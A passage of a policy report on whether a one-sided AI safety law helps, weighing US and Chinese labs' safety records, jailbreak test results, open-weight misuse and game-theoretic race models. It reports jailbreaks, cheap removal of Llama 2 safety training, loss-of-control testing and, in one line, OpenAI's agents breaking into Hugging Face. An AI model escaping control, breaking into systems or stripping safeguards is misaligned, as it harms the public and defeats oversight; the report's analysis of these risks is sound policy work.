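The Future of Life Institute's index is the best available comparison of companies' safety practices. Its experts graded 37 indicators in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The table shows the overall scores and the scores in three of the areas. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for controlling very powerful AI, its internal monitoring and its safety research.

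| Company | Country | Overall score | Current harms | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | B- | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | 0.88 | C- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | C- | F | F |
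| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The American companies averaged 1.8 and the Chinese ones 0.7, which supports the claim that American developers are more careful. But Anthropic's lead over xAI is almost twice the gap between the national averages. So, by this measure, a law that let xAI overtake Anthropic could harm safety more than one that let an average Chinese company overtake an average American one. Z.ai and Alibaba also did better on current harms than Meta and xAI, as one would expect given that Chinese rules concentrate on those harms.

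The index partly measures openness, so a company that publishes little gets low marks even if it does good work in private. Only one of the three Chinese companies, Z.ai, answered the institute's survey, and none had published a full safety framework. The reviewers thought that Z.ai and Alibaba owed their grades largely to Chinese regulation, and described leaving existential safety to the government as "complete passivity".

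Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes a set organised through a state-backed institute, and notes that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. The Chinese companies that signed the international commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul had not fulfilled them, though companies elsewhere also had a mixed record. Shanghai AI Lab, which the state supports, did better, working with Concordia AI on a framework for managing frontier risks and publishing test results alongside it.

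Chinese developers had a poor record of publishing safety tests until recently. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only three of the 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases, apparently Chinese, between 2021 and September 2026. Only 3.6 percent of those releases (about 31) came with a safety report from the developer.

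Several large Chinese companies became more careful about safety in the autumn of 2026. In November Tencent (2026) announced its Hy4 model and promised to publish a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks. The 81-page card made Tencent the first major Chinese AI company to include outside tests of frontier risks, according to Thorbecke. DeepSeek paid an outside organisation to examine whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.

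These steps are voluntary, and most are too new to know whether they will last, while leading American companies have published system cards for years. Still, the industry has changed since the 2025 figures, which weakens any argument against regulation that relies on them. Chinese developers can also learn from published American safety research, and Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's methods.

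### What independent tests found

Tests of the models themselves are less favourable to Chinese developers. Anthropic notes that when CAISI used a common jailbreak (wording that gets around a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers far more often than American frontier models.

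Kimi K3 followed in July. UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out offensive hacking. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison of hacking scores doesn't measure how often each model refuses. But the public gets the American models with safeguards on. Kimi K3 was weaker than the best American models, yet the testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once somebody gave it access. Their simulated network had no active defenders, so real attacks would often be harder.

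CAISI and Anthropic are both American, and Anthropic competes with these companies, but Chinese testers have found similar weaknesses. Concordia AI reports that a state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that CAICT's tests have found high risks but that it anonymises most of the results. Customers and journalists therefore can't put pressure on the worst company. CAICT has since added frontier risks to its tests, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

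Refusal rates are some evidence of how well a model is protected against misuse, but very little evidence about loss of control. A model can refuse every question about pathogens and still break out of its test environment. Thorbecke reports that a Shanghai safety lab with ties to Fudan University examined five leading open-weight models and found the building blocks of loss of control already appearing. Concordia AI, which monitors models from several countries, found in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Weak protection against loss of control is therefore not limited to Chinese models, and the American and British incidents of the summer involved American models.

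### What releasing the weights does to misuse risk

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, filter requests and answers, ban accounts, and fix safeguards that fail. It gives up nearly all of this control if it releases the model's weights, and it cannot recall them once people have copied them. Users can then run the model without any filter and train it further so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, and the resulting model refused only about 1 percent of harmful requests.

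This weakens the comparison between R1's 94 percent and the American models' 8 percent. If DeepSeek had trained R1 to refuse almost everything, a determined attacker could have downloaded the weights and undone the training. But better refusals would still have stopped careless and impulsive users, and anyone using DeepSeek's own app.

Withholding dangerous knowledge during training offers more lasting protection because it leaves less for an attacker to unlock. Chang (2026), in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*, reports that Tencent limited the cybersecurity data it used to train Hy4 for this reason. But defenders need much of the same knowledge. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, argue for combining technical safeguards with new standards and efforts to prepare society for misuse.

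Open weights also have safety benefits. Chinese developers argue that cybersecurity teams can inspect and adapt an open-weight model for defensive work, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). According to TC260, users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and no developer can repair every copy, but outsiders struggle to audit a closed model.

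Beijing has so far accepted the risk of open models. In July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Xi urged a Shanghai conference to "encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not regard the open release of K3, DeepSeek V4 or GLM-5.2 as an unacceptable risk. Open models are attractive commercially and diplomatically, Trivium China explains, because popular ones bring foreign users onto Chinese technology while cheap American alternatives are scarce.

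China's policy on open-weight models may change as the models improve. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says China may introduce different rules for different levels of risk. China introduced export controls on AI in October, though Concordia AI concluded that they would not end open release. Some companies are already choosing not to release some models openly, including Alibaba, which kept the stronger version of its latest flagship model closed.

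*Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls Chinese advanced AI a serious and growing threat to American national security. At least seven Chinese developers now release capable models with open weights. Because these models are already available, much of that threat exists whether or not Congress passes a safety law, but a law could change the timing. Open-weight models currently trail the best closed ones by several months, and UK AISI, quoted by Clark, says this lag gives cyber defenders "a short window to prepare". During that time, a company with a closed model can help software makers find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same ability.

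If Chinese developers took the lead and kept releasing their best weights, this window would close, so there is good reason to think that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous for misuse. They might stop releasing them, however, because a company in the lead would have more to lose by doing so. The danger also does not come only from China, since American and European companies release open weights too, and the US government has come to regard such models as strategically valuable.

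### The United States by the same standards

*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the US federal government's reviews of frontier models are voluntary and that President Trump has called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with some role in frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for testing models or deciding whether to release them. It describes a similar problem in China.

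California's law gives the United States a binding rule on catastrophic risk that China seems to lack, although the White House wants to override such laws. China's regulators have stronger powers but use them mostly to control speech. If the Chinese government decided that chatbots had to pass a test for help with biological weapons, its internet regulator, the CAC, could add the test to an assessment that companies already undergo, while the US government would need a new law.

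America's advantage therefore comes mainly from a few companies, which can drop their voluntary safety measures. The leading ones have already weakened their promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute also found that public reassurances from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or stance on legislation. The companies with the best grades also build the most capable models, so good grades don't necessarily mean low risk. A company with average safeguards and a weaker model may be less dangerous today, but its average safeguards would matter more if it took the lead.

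American political aims deserve the same scrutiny as Chinese ones. Early in 2026 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to remove two contract limits that barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses and had gradually reversed those bans since 2024.

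The dispute also shows a difference between the two countries. Anthropic refused in public, sued the government and kept selling its models to everyone else. A Chinese company could hardly expect to do that, and China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. American courts, elections and newspapers make it harder for one government to seize permanent power with AI, but they might not stop a president with exclusive control of a far superior system.

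### The Gulf states and Russia

There is much less evidence about other countries that might gain. The index covers no company from the Gulf or Russia. Two Emirati organisations, the AI company G42 and the state-funded Technology Innovation Institute, signed the Seoul commitments, and G42 published a frontier safety framework in 2025. Most Chinese developers had done less by then. But neither Emirati organisation has built a frontier model, so nobody has seen how they would handle a dangerous one.

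The Gulf is more likely to gain by hosting American companies. An American developer that moved its training to Abu Dhabi would bring its staff, methods and safety team, so its models might be no more likely to escape control than before. But it would lose some outside supervision and depend on a government that tolerates little political opposition and could demand access to the models or the data centre. Such a move should therefore worry people who mainly fear domination more than those who mainly fear loss of control.

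Russia has its own AI developers, such as Sber and Yandex, but sanctions limit its access to advanced chips and it is far from the frontier. Its political aims are probably the most alarming of any likely beneficiary. In 2024 it was one of three countries that voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, while 166 voted for it. But Russia would gain very little from an American safety law, because it would have to overtake China as well.

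### How much worse would a Chinese lead be?

Amodei makes the strongest claims. In the September essay that Bauschard quotes, Amodei writes that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies "are carefully preventing". Amodei adds that even if those projects avoided the risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

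Anthropic says that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that those people can refuse or defect. Powerful AI may remove that need. The company cites Xinjiang, where the authorities already combine facial recognition, biometric data and the monitoring of communications. It also says that China's army is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had been first to build a model as good at finding software flaws as Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws.

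Amodei's claim about alignment is the weaker of his two claims. American companies do more on safety than Chinese ones, but the best grade for existential safety was a D+, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An AI system that escapes control is equally dangerous wherever it was built, so the country matters only to the extent that it changes the chance of an escape. The evidence that it does is a modest gap in safety practice, which seems to have been narrowing since the autumn.

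Thorbecke suggests that the difference might even favour China, because a party obsessed with control has little incentive to let autonomous machines threaten its power. That is a real motive for caution, but the same obsession can keep bad news from the people who need it. When the doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues about a new respiratory illness in Wuhan at the end of 2019, police reprimanded him for spreading rumours. An engineer who found signs of deception in a flagship Chinese model might keep quiet for fear of similar treatment.

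The evidence for domestic repression is much better, but a government can monitor its own citizens with models several months behind the frontier, and China will have those whatever Congress decides. The size of any American lead would therefore make little difference to people in Xinjiang. Export controls on chips might help somewhat, since mass surveillance needs a lot of computing power.

A lead matters more for military power and hacking, where being first can be decisive if the other side has no defence ready. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, which Amodei does not say in his essay. Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself. When Amodei writes about loss of control, AI may escape everyone's control, but when he writes about China, he treats the same technology as an obedient tool of the state. Amodei can fairly reply that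 these are alternative outcomes, each with its own probability, and that he fears both. But he then cannot count the full probability of each, because in every case where a Chinese system escapes control, the party has not used it to dominate anyone.

Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, disputes the military claim in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He writes that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the army. This contradicts Anthropic less than it seems to, because an army can use a civilian company's open-weight model without any connection to the company. Triolo also makes a stronger argument, that if Beijing came to believe American companies were close to a decisive advantage, it might act against Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. A fair comparison therefore has to count the dangers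 of a large American lead.

These judgements strongly affect whether a safety law does more harm than good. In the earlier example of a weak law and a 60 percent risk of catastrophe from outsiders, the law did harm once it cut American developers' chance of building the decisive system by more than about two percentage points. Someone who considers only loss of control, and takes the gap in safety practice to mean a 25 percent risk in China, would put that threshold at 15 points. The numbers are illustrative, but most of the difference between 25 and 60 percent has to come from the risk of domination, which has less evidence behind it than any other part of the case.

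## What do models of AI races say about restraint by one side?

A one-sided law's effect on risk depends partly on how rivals respond. Game theorists try to predict that response from what each competitor wants and knows. Nobody has tested their models on a real AI race, so the percentages the models produce are illustrations of arguments, not forecasts. Their results also differ on whether restraint by one side helps, mostly because the models use different assumptions about the rival.

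### Why a close race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and much of the later work draws on it. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team whose capability minus safety is highest wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

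Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect a payoff of *s*(1 − *e*). To win instead, it has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also roughly its expected payoff. The follower gives up if the first payoff is at least as large as the second, which means that

*s* ≤ Δ / *e*.

The leader picks the highest safety level that meets this condition. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.6 produces a 40 percent risk of disaster and a lead of 0.3 produces a 70 percent risk. This supports the case for protecting the American lead. But higher enmity has the same effect as a smaller lead, so convincing Americans that a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction also makes the race more dangerous.

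More teams usually raise the risk of disaster, because the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. More information about capability also raises the risk. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, a team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if that team wins, and each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent for two uninformed teams and 67 percent for two informed ones. For five teams, it is 80 percent and 83 percent.

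The model by Armstrong and colleagues does not include a law, but one that binds only the leader can be added. When the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, a law that raises the leader's safety level from 0.3 to 0.5 lets the follower win with a level of just under 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 70 to 80 percent. If the law demands 0.9 instead, the follower can win with almost 0.6, and the risk falls to about 40 percent. Either law lets the follower win, but the stricter one lets it win while taking more precautions. The model assumes that the same precautions protect both teams equally, so the second result will not reassure people who think China is worse at safety.

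### Three labs that share a hazard

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models competition among three labs over the period from automated software engineering to expert-level AI, the same period as Gan's model of pacing rules. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. The most successful lab wins a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

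If one of the three labs speeds up alone, it adds a third as much danger as all three would together, but it gets the whole benefit of finishing sooner. Gan calls this the hazard externality. It resembles pollution, where a factory keeps all the profits from its production but its neighbours bear some of the harm from its smoke.

To measure the effect, Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the hazard before a lab will accept it. If one rule governed all the labs, the answer would be the monthly discount rate *r*, which reflects the cost of getting paid later. For each of *N* racing labs, it is

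*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *κ* is the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning the prize, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, a *κ* of 0.075 and a *π* of one half. A common rule would then accept a month's delay for a hazard reduction of 0.25 percent. A racing lab requires about 8.3 percent, of which 7.5 points come from competition for the prize.

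| Situation | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 5.8% |

The lowest figure requires an extreme rule under which labs spend only 0.06 percent of their compute on capability research. If a common rule also made every lab spend 25 percent on safety, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

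When one lab alone slows to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of compute, so the industry's risk falls only to 57 percent. But if the prize is small compared with the rest of a company's value, rivals respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also reduces risk less than one might expect. If every lab has to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, racing labs stop serving customers and put all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only to 53.6 percent. Gan similarly expects that the White House Accord will not slow the race, because it sets no speed limit.

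Many of these numbers are inputs to the model, including the AI Futures Project's 18 months and 75 percent. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research and then chose *κ* to produce that share. The model therefore shows what a common rule would change if labs race this hard, but not whether they do. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent, a common rule would reduce it to 3.8 percent. Cooperation would still help, but there would be much less risk to remove.

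### When one country pauses

One-sided restraint does far better in *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan's companion paper on two rival countries. The follower starts six months behind and advances by doing its own research and by learning from the leader. Learning closes 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month.

If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn as it gets closer. Let *a* be the speed of the follower's own research, *G* the gap when the leader stops, and *δ* the share of the gap that learning closes each month. If *a* stays constant, catching up takes

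*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months.

If the follower initially makes about four times as much progress by learning from the leader as it does through its own research, the leader can stop for twice as long as its original lead before the follower overtakes it. Gan's full model lets research accelerate, and he calibrated it to give the same result, so a leader six months ahead can stop for 12 months.

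In this model, the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if only the leader pauses for a year, and 27 percent if both pause, so almost all the benefit is available without the follower's agreement. The leader still finishes first after pausing, because a follower that has caught up has nothing left to copy and does its own research at only 13 percent of the leader's pace.

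This result depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that whoever finishes first ends the danger from both countries, for example by defending everyone against unsafe AI. If each country's AI remains dangerous until that country finishes, even a two-year pause by both leaves the risk at 79 percent, compared with 7 percent under the original assumption. The second is that the follower depends heavily on the leader. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Chinese developers learn from American ones but also do their own serious research, and nobody has measured how much of their progress comes from each.

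The timing of a slowdown also matters. Gan finds that two domestic rules, a ceiling on monthly risk and a rule resembling the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, lower the risk from the leader's own AI but raise global risk when the follower races. Both cause most of their delay late in the period, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous level of capability.

Gan then asks whether both countries would keep a promise to pause. In an example with invented payoffs, each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2, while the one it deceives gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause. If a cheat who is caught in time falls back to the racing payoff of 1.0, and the chance of being caught is *c*, honesty pays when

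2.5 ≥ 1.0*c* + 3.2(1 − *c*).

That requires a *c* of only about 32 percent. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the time a secret project would need to catch up falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Monitoring therefore has to become quicker and more expensive, and in Gan's example it stops being worth the cost after about 19 months.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that the dilemma exists. They argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is not in a state's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race too. If they are right, the payoff of 3.2 for cheating is too high, and agreements need less policing.

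### A leader that waits

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two profit-seeking firms might slow down without any agreement or law. Each firm develops its capability at any speed it chooses from 0 to 1, and can change that speed at any time. Safety, which covers alignment research and society's preparations, improves at a fixed speed *v*, below the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the danger does not fall as the gap grows. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate, *β*.

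In one possible outcome, both firms race forever. In another, the follower races until it catches up, while the leader gets a chosen distance ahead of safety and then waits for its rival or for safety to catch up. Once the firms are level and safety has caught up, both advance at speed *v*. The follower has good reason not to slow down earlier, because the leader is less willing to wait for a slow follower.

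The conditions are easiest to derive if the danger is a constant *λ* whenever capability is ahead of safety. Compared with keeping to the speed of safety, racing together makes each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *v*)(*α* − *β*) but exposes both firms to *λ*. If *λ* is smaller than that gain, neither firm will hold back for long. If the rival will race whatever happens, racing too, instead of slowing to the speed of safety, adds (1 − *v*)*α* to the growth of a firm's own profits. If *λ* is larger than that, the firm does better to slow down even though its rival won't.

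Between the two thresholds, both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and *v* at one half, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, near the top of this range, a leader that slows down for a rival that never does gets a payoff only 1.5 percent lower than if it had raced. When the danger is that high, a leader loses little by slowing down to find out whether its rival will do the same.

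However, the leader loses its whole lead by waiting. A company might accept equal profits in a safer industry, but an American government that regards Chinese parity as a disaster would not consider that outcome a success. The model also takes the speed of safety progress as given, so it leaves out the possibility that a pause would free researchers to work on safety or that a race would leave them short of resources.

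Waiting is riskier when firms can't see each other's capabilities. Suppose a firm can see a rival's model only when it goes on sale, after a delay of *L*. A firm that secretly races builds a lead of *L*(1 − *v*) before its rival can respond, and may keep that lead afterwards. In the middle range of danger, mutual restraint therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside companies could shorten the delay.

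Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react later. Learning that a rival is close then only encourages a team to cut corners. When competitors can respond to each other over time, they can also use information to punish cheating. American and Chinese developers release new models every few months, so their situation seems closer to the second case, except perhaps in the last stage of a very fast takeoff.

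### Would a worse catastrophe deter anyone?

It seems natural that states would hold back if the possible catastrophe were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would make no difference. Two players compete to deploy an AI worth *V*, at a cost of *I*. With probability *q* the AI is safe, and the player who deploys second gets a share *S* of its value. Otherwise both suffer a loss of *D*. The payoffs are:

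First to deploy = (1 − *S*)*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*

Second = *SqV* − (1 − *q*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better than going second whenever *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*q*), a threshold that does not depend on *D*. But going first has a positive expected value only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *q*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*q*). Tan calls the range of *V* between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

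For example, let *q* be 0.8, *I* be 10, *D* be 100 and *S* be zero. The suicide region then covers values of *V* from 12.5 to 37.5. If *V* is 30, the expected payoff is −6 for going first and −20 for going second, so both players try to go first even though they expect to lose by it. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, with *D* at 1,000, the upper limit of the region would rise to 262.5.

The result is even stronger if a player thinks it is more careful than its rival. Going first then brings an extra benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium, equal to *D* multiplied by the difference between the two safety probabilities. If a player gives its own AI a 0.8 probability of being safe and its rival's 0.7, the premium in this example is 10, enough to cover the whole cost of deployment. This is an argument against one-sided regulation, because the more someone fears catastrophe, the more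 they want the careful side to hurry. A player who is right about being safer may reduce the danger by going first. But if each player thinks it is the safer one, both hurry even though at least one of them is wrong.

Tan's conclusion depends on the rival deploying at the same risk if the first player holds back. If holding back might persuade the rival to do the same, or give it time to make its AI safer, the losses no longer cancel, and a larger *D* does discourage racing.

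*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that restraint does reduce the danger. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely. In the paper's model, each of two states either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI safe. A state that pauses can still win, so "pause" here means slow and careful development more than a complete stop. Because a careful winner causes no catastrophe, each state's choice affects the total risk, and how bad a catastrophe would be again matters to that choice.

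This produces four possible situations. In the first, both states race. In the second, both pause. In the third, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. In the fourth, which the paper calls Subversion, the leader pauses out of self-interest while the follower races to overtake it. Opponents of American regulation fear this situation, although here the leader chooses to pause knowing what the follower will do.

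### A worked example with two states

The same model can show when restraint by the leader alone lowers the total risk. The leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*/0.1)),

where *e* is now the usual mathematical constant and *x* is the leader's net advantage. If both states race, *x* equals the leader's lead. If the leader pauses alone, *x* is 0.15 lower, because in this model giving up 0.15 of safety buys 0.15 of speed.

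Roussel and colleagues give both states the same 15 percent risk when they race. Under that assumption, a pause by the leader always lowers the chance of catastrophe, because the leader becomes safe and the follower is no more dangerous than the leader was. The table shows what happens if the follower's AI instead has a 30 percent risk at the same speed, which tests the argument about careless rivals. Only the size of the lead changes.

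| Lead | Leader wins if both race | Leader wins if it pauses alone | Total risk if both race | Total risk if the leader pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 95% | 82% | 15.7% | 5.5% |
| 0.10 | 73% | 38% | 19.0% | 18.7% |
| 0 | 50% | 18% | 22.5% | 24.5% |

For a law that removes all of the leader's own risk, the earlier break-even formula implies that restraint removes about two thirds of the overall risk when the lead is 0.30, which is twice the lead that the pause uses up. Restraint makes almost no difference when the lead is 0.10, and it raises the risk when the race is level.

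A milder rule can help even where a full pause does harm. In the level race, suppose a law lowers the leader's risk from 15 to 12 percent and its speed by 0.03. The leader then wins 43 percent of the time, and the total risk falls slightly, from 22.5 to 22.3 percent. With the law added to Armstrong's model, by contrast, the weak rule did harm and the strict one helped. The results differ because the follower in that model adjusted its own safety to do just enough to win, while here its risk is fixed. So whether a mild or a strict one-sided rule is more likely to raise risk depends on whether the follower becomes more careful once it is comfortably ahead.

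The formulas also show what each state would choose for itself. If the risks are again equal at 15 percent and the loser of the race gets nothing, a leader that is 0.30 ahead does better by pausing, whatever the follower does and however mild the catastrophe. The follower joins in only if its loss from a catastrophe would be at least 3.9 times the value of winning. With a lead of 0.10, a joint pause becomes stable when both states would lose at least 2.8 times the value of winning in a catastrophe, but the leader will pause alone only above 4.3 times. Someone who believes that losing control of AI would mean extinction should find these thresholds easy to pass, though someone who expects a serious but recoverable accident might not.

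### Rules that help, do nothing or backfire

Some models are about when regulating everyone in a race is a good idea. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) compares safe teams with unsafe ones that work *k* times as fast but lose everything with probability *f*. When the prize is close, it matters far more than any income along the way, so if all teams are unsafe, each can expect *k*(1 − *f*) times what it would get if all were safe. Safety is therefore better for the group when *f* is greater than 1 − 1/*k*.

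Individual teams are harder to persuade to be safe. Two teams of the same kind share the prize, but an unsafe team facing a safe one wins all of it. Averaged over both kinds of opponent, a safe team gets a quarter of the prize, and an unsafe team gets three quarters of it multiplied by *k*(1 − *f*). Teams that imitate the more successful kind therefore become safe only when *f* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*k*).

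If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between the two thresholds, teams choose to be unsafe although all would be better off if everyone were safe, so regulation helps. Above 78 percent, the danger alone makes teams careful, and regulation changes nothing. Below 33 percent, regulation makes them worse off by delaying the prize. When the prize is far away, careful behaviour spreads more easily, and Han and colleagues find cases where society would gain from encouraging teams to take more risk.

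The model counts only the competitors' gains and losses, so a 30 percent chance of disaster can count as acceptable in it. People outside the race would bear most of the harm from a real catastrophe, and including their losses would lower the threshold at which regulation helps. The model's result therefore does not justify leaving catastrophic AI risks unregulated.

There is a little evidence about how people play such games. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants responded to their opponent's last move and were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. If governments behave similarly, a follower might become more careful as it catches up, and a leader might become less careful if it falls behind. The experiment is weak evidence about governments, though, because its players risked very little.

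A law can also backfire within one country if it binds the wrong companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for users such as hospitals. Both make the AI somewhat safer because customers will pay for safety, and they share the revenue.

Suppose, for example, that a developer and a specialist each earn 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product, and that adding *x* units costs a company *x*²/2. Without regulation, each company adds one unit, so the product has a safety level of 2 and the developer makes a profit of 1.5. Now suppose a law requires the specialist to sell products with a safety level of at least 1.6. The developer can then add nothing, because the specialist still makes a small profit by adding all 1.6 units itself. The developer's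 profit rises to 1.6, and the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

A minimum standard for the developer as well would prevent this. Laufer and colleagues find that well-chosen rules for both companies can leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part. Their result is a reason for caution about laws that regulate only the schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI. It has little bearing on rules for frontier developers, such as SB 53. Safety in their model is also a feature that customers pay for, but few customers will pay more for a chatbot because it is less likely to help a stranger make a biological weapon.

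### From companies to countries

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. However, Congress could impose Gan's common rule on three American labs, while no government can impose one on both countries. Countries can therefore get the large gains from a common rule only if they keep an agreement voluntarily.

States have more to lose than companies do, both from a disaster and from losing the race. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that lose only their future profits in a disaster, and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society. A government has at least some reason to care whether its citizens survive. But a company that loses a race may go out of business, while a government may fear military defeat. The models represent this fear as high enmity or a winner-takes-all race, and it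 makes racing more attractive.

These models leave out Taiwan and some of the options governments have. The United States can slow the follower directly by restricting chip exports or protecting its companies' research from theft. In Gan's two-country model, such measures lengthen the time the follower needs to catch up, so the leader could pause for longer. The follower might respond by subsidising its own chips or threatening retaliation elsewhere.

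Finally, a state is not a single player with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president also competes in elections every four years, which can reward short-term choices that are bad for the country. In China, agencies and companies with different interests shape policy. Estimates of how far behind China is can help modelers set the size of the lead, but it is much harder to estimate from outside how bad Chinese leaders think losing control of AI would be, and their public statements on it conflict.

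## Does regulating at home help or hinder cooperation between rival states?

A safety law can help a government reach an agreement with a rival if it shows good faith and lets officials check their own companies. It can hinder an agreement if it concedes something the government could have traded for a concession from the rival. Both effects grow with the law's burden on developers. California's disclosure law delays developers by less than a week, so it is unlikely to impress Beijing and concedes almost nothing. A one-year pause would show good faith much more clearly, but it would also concede much more.

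### What a law can give away and what it can build

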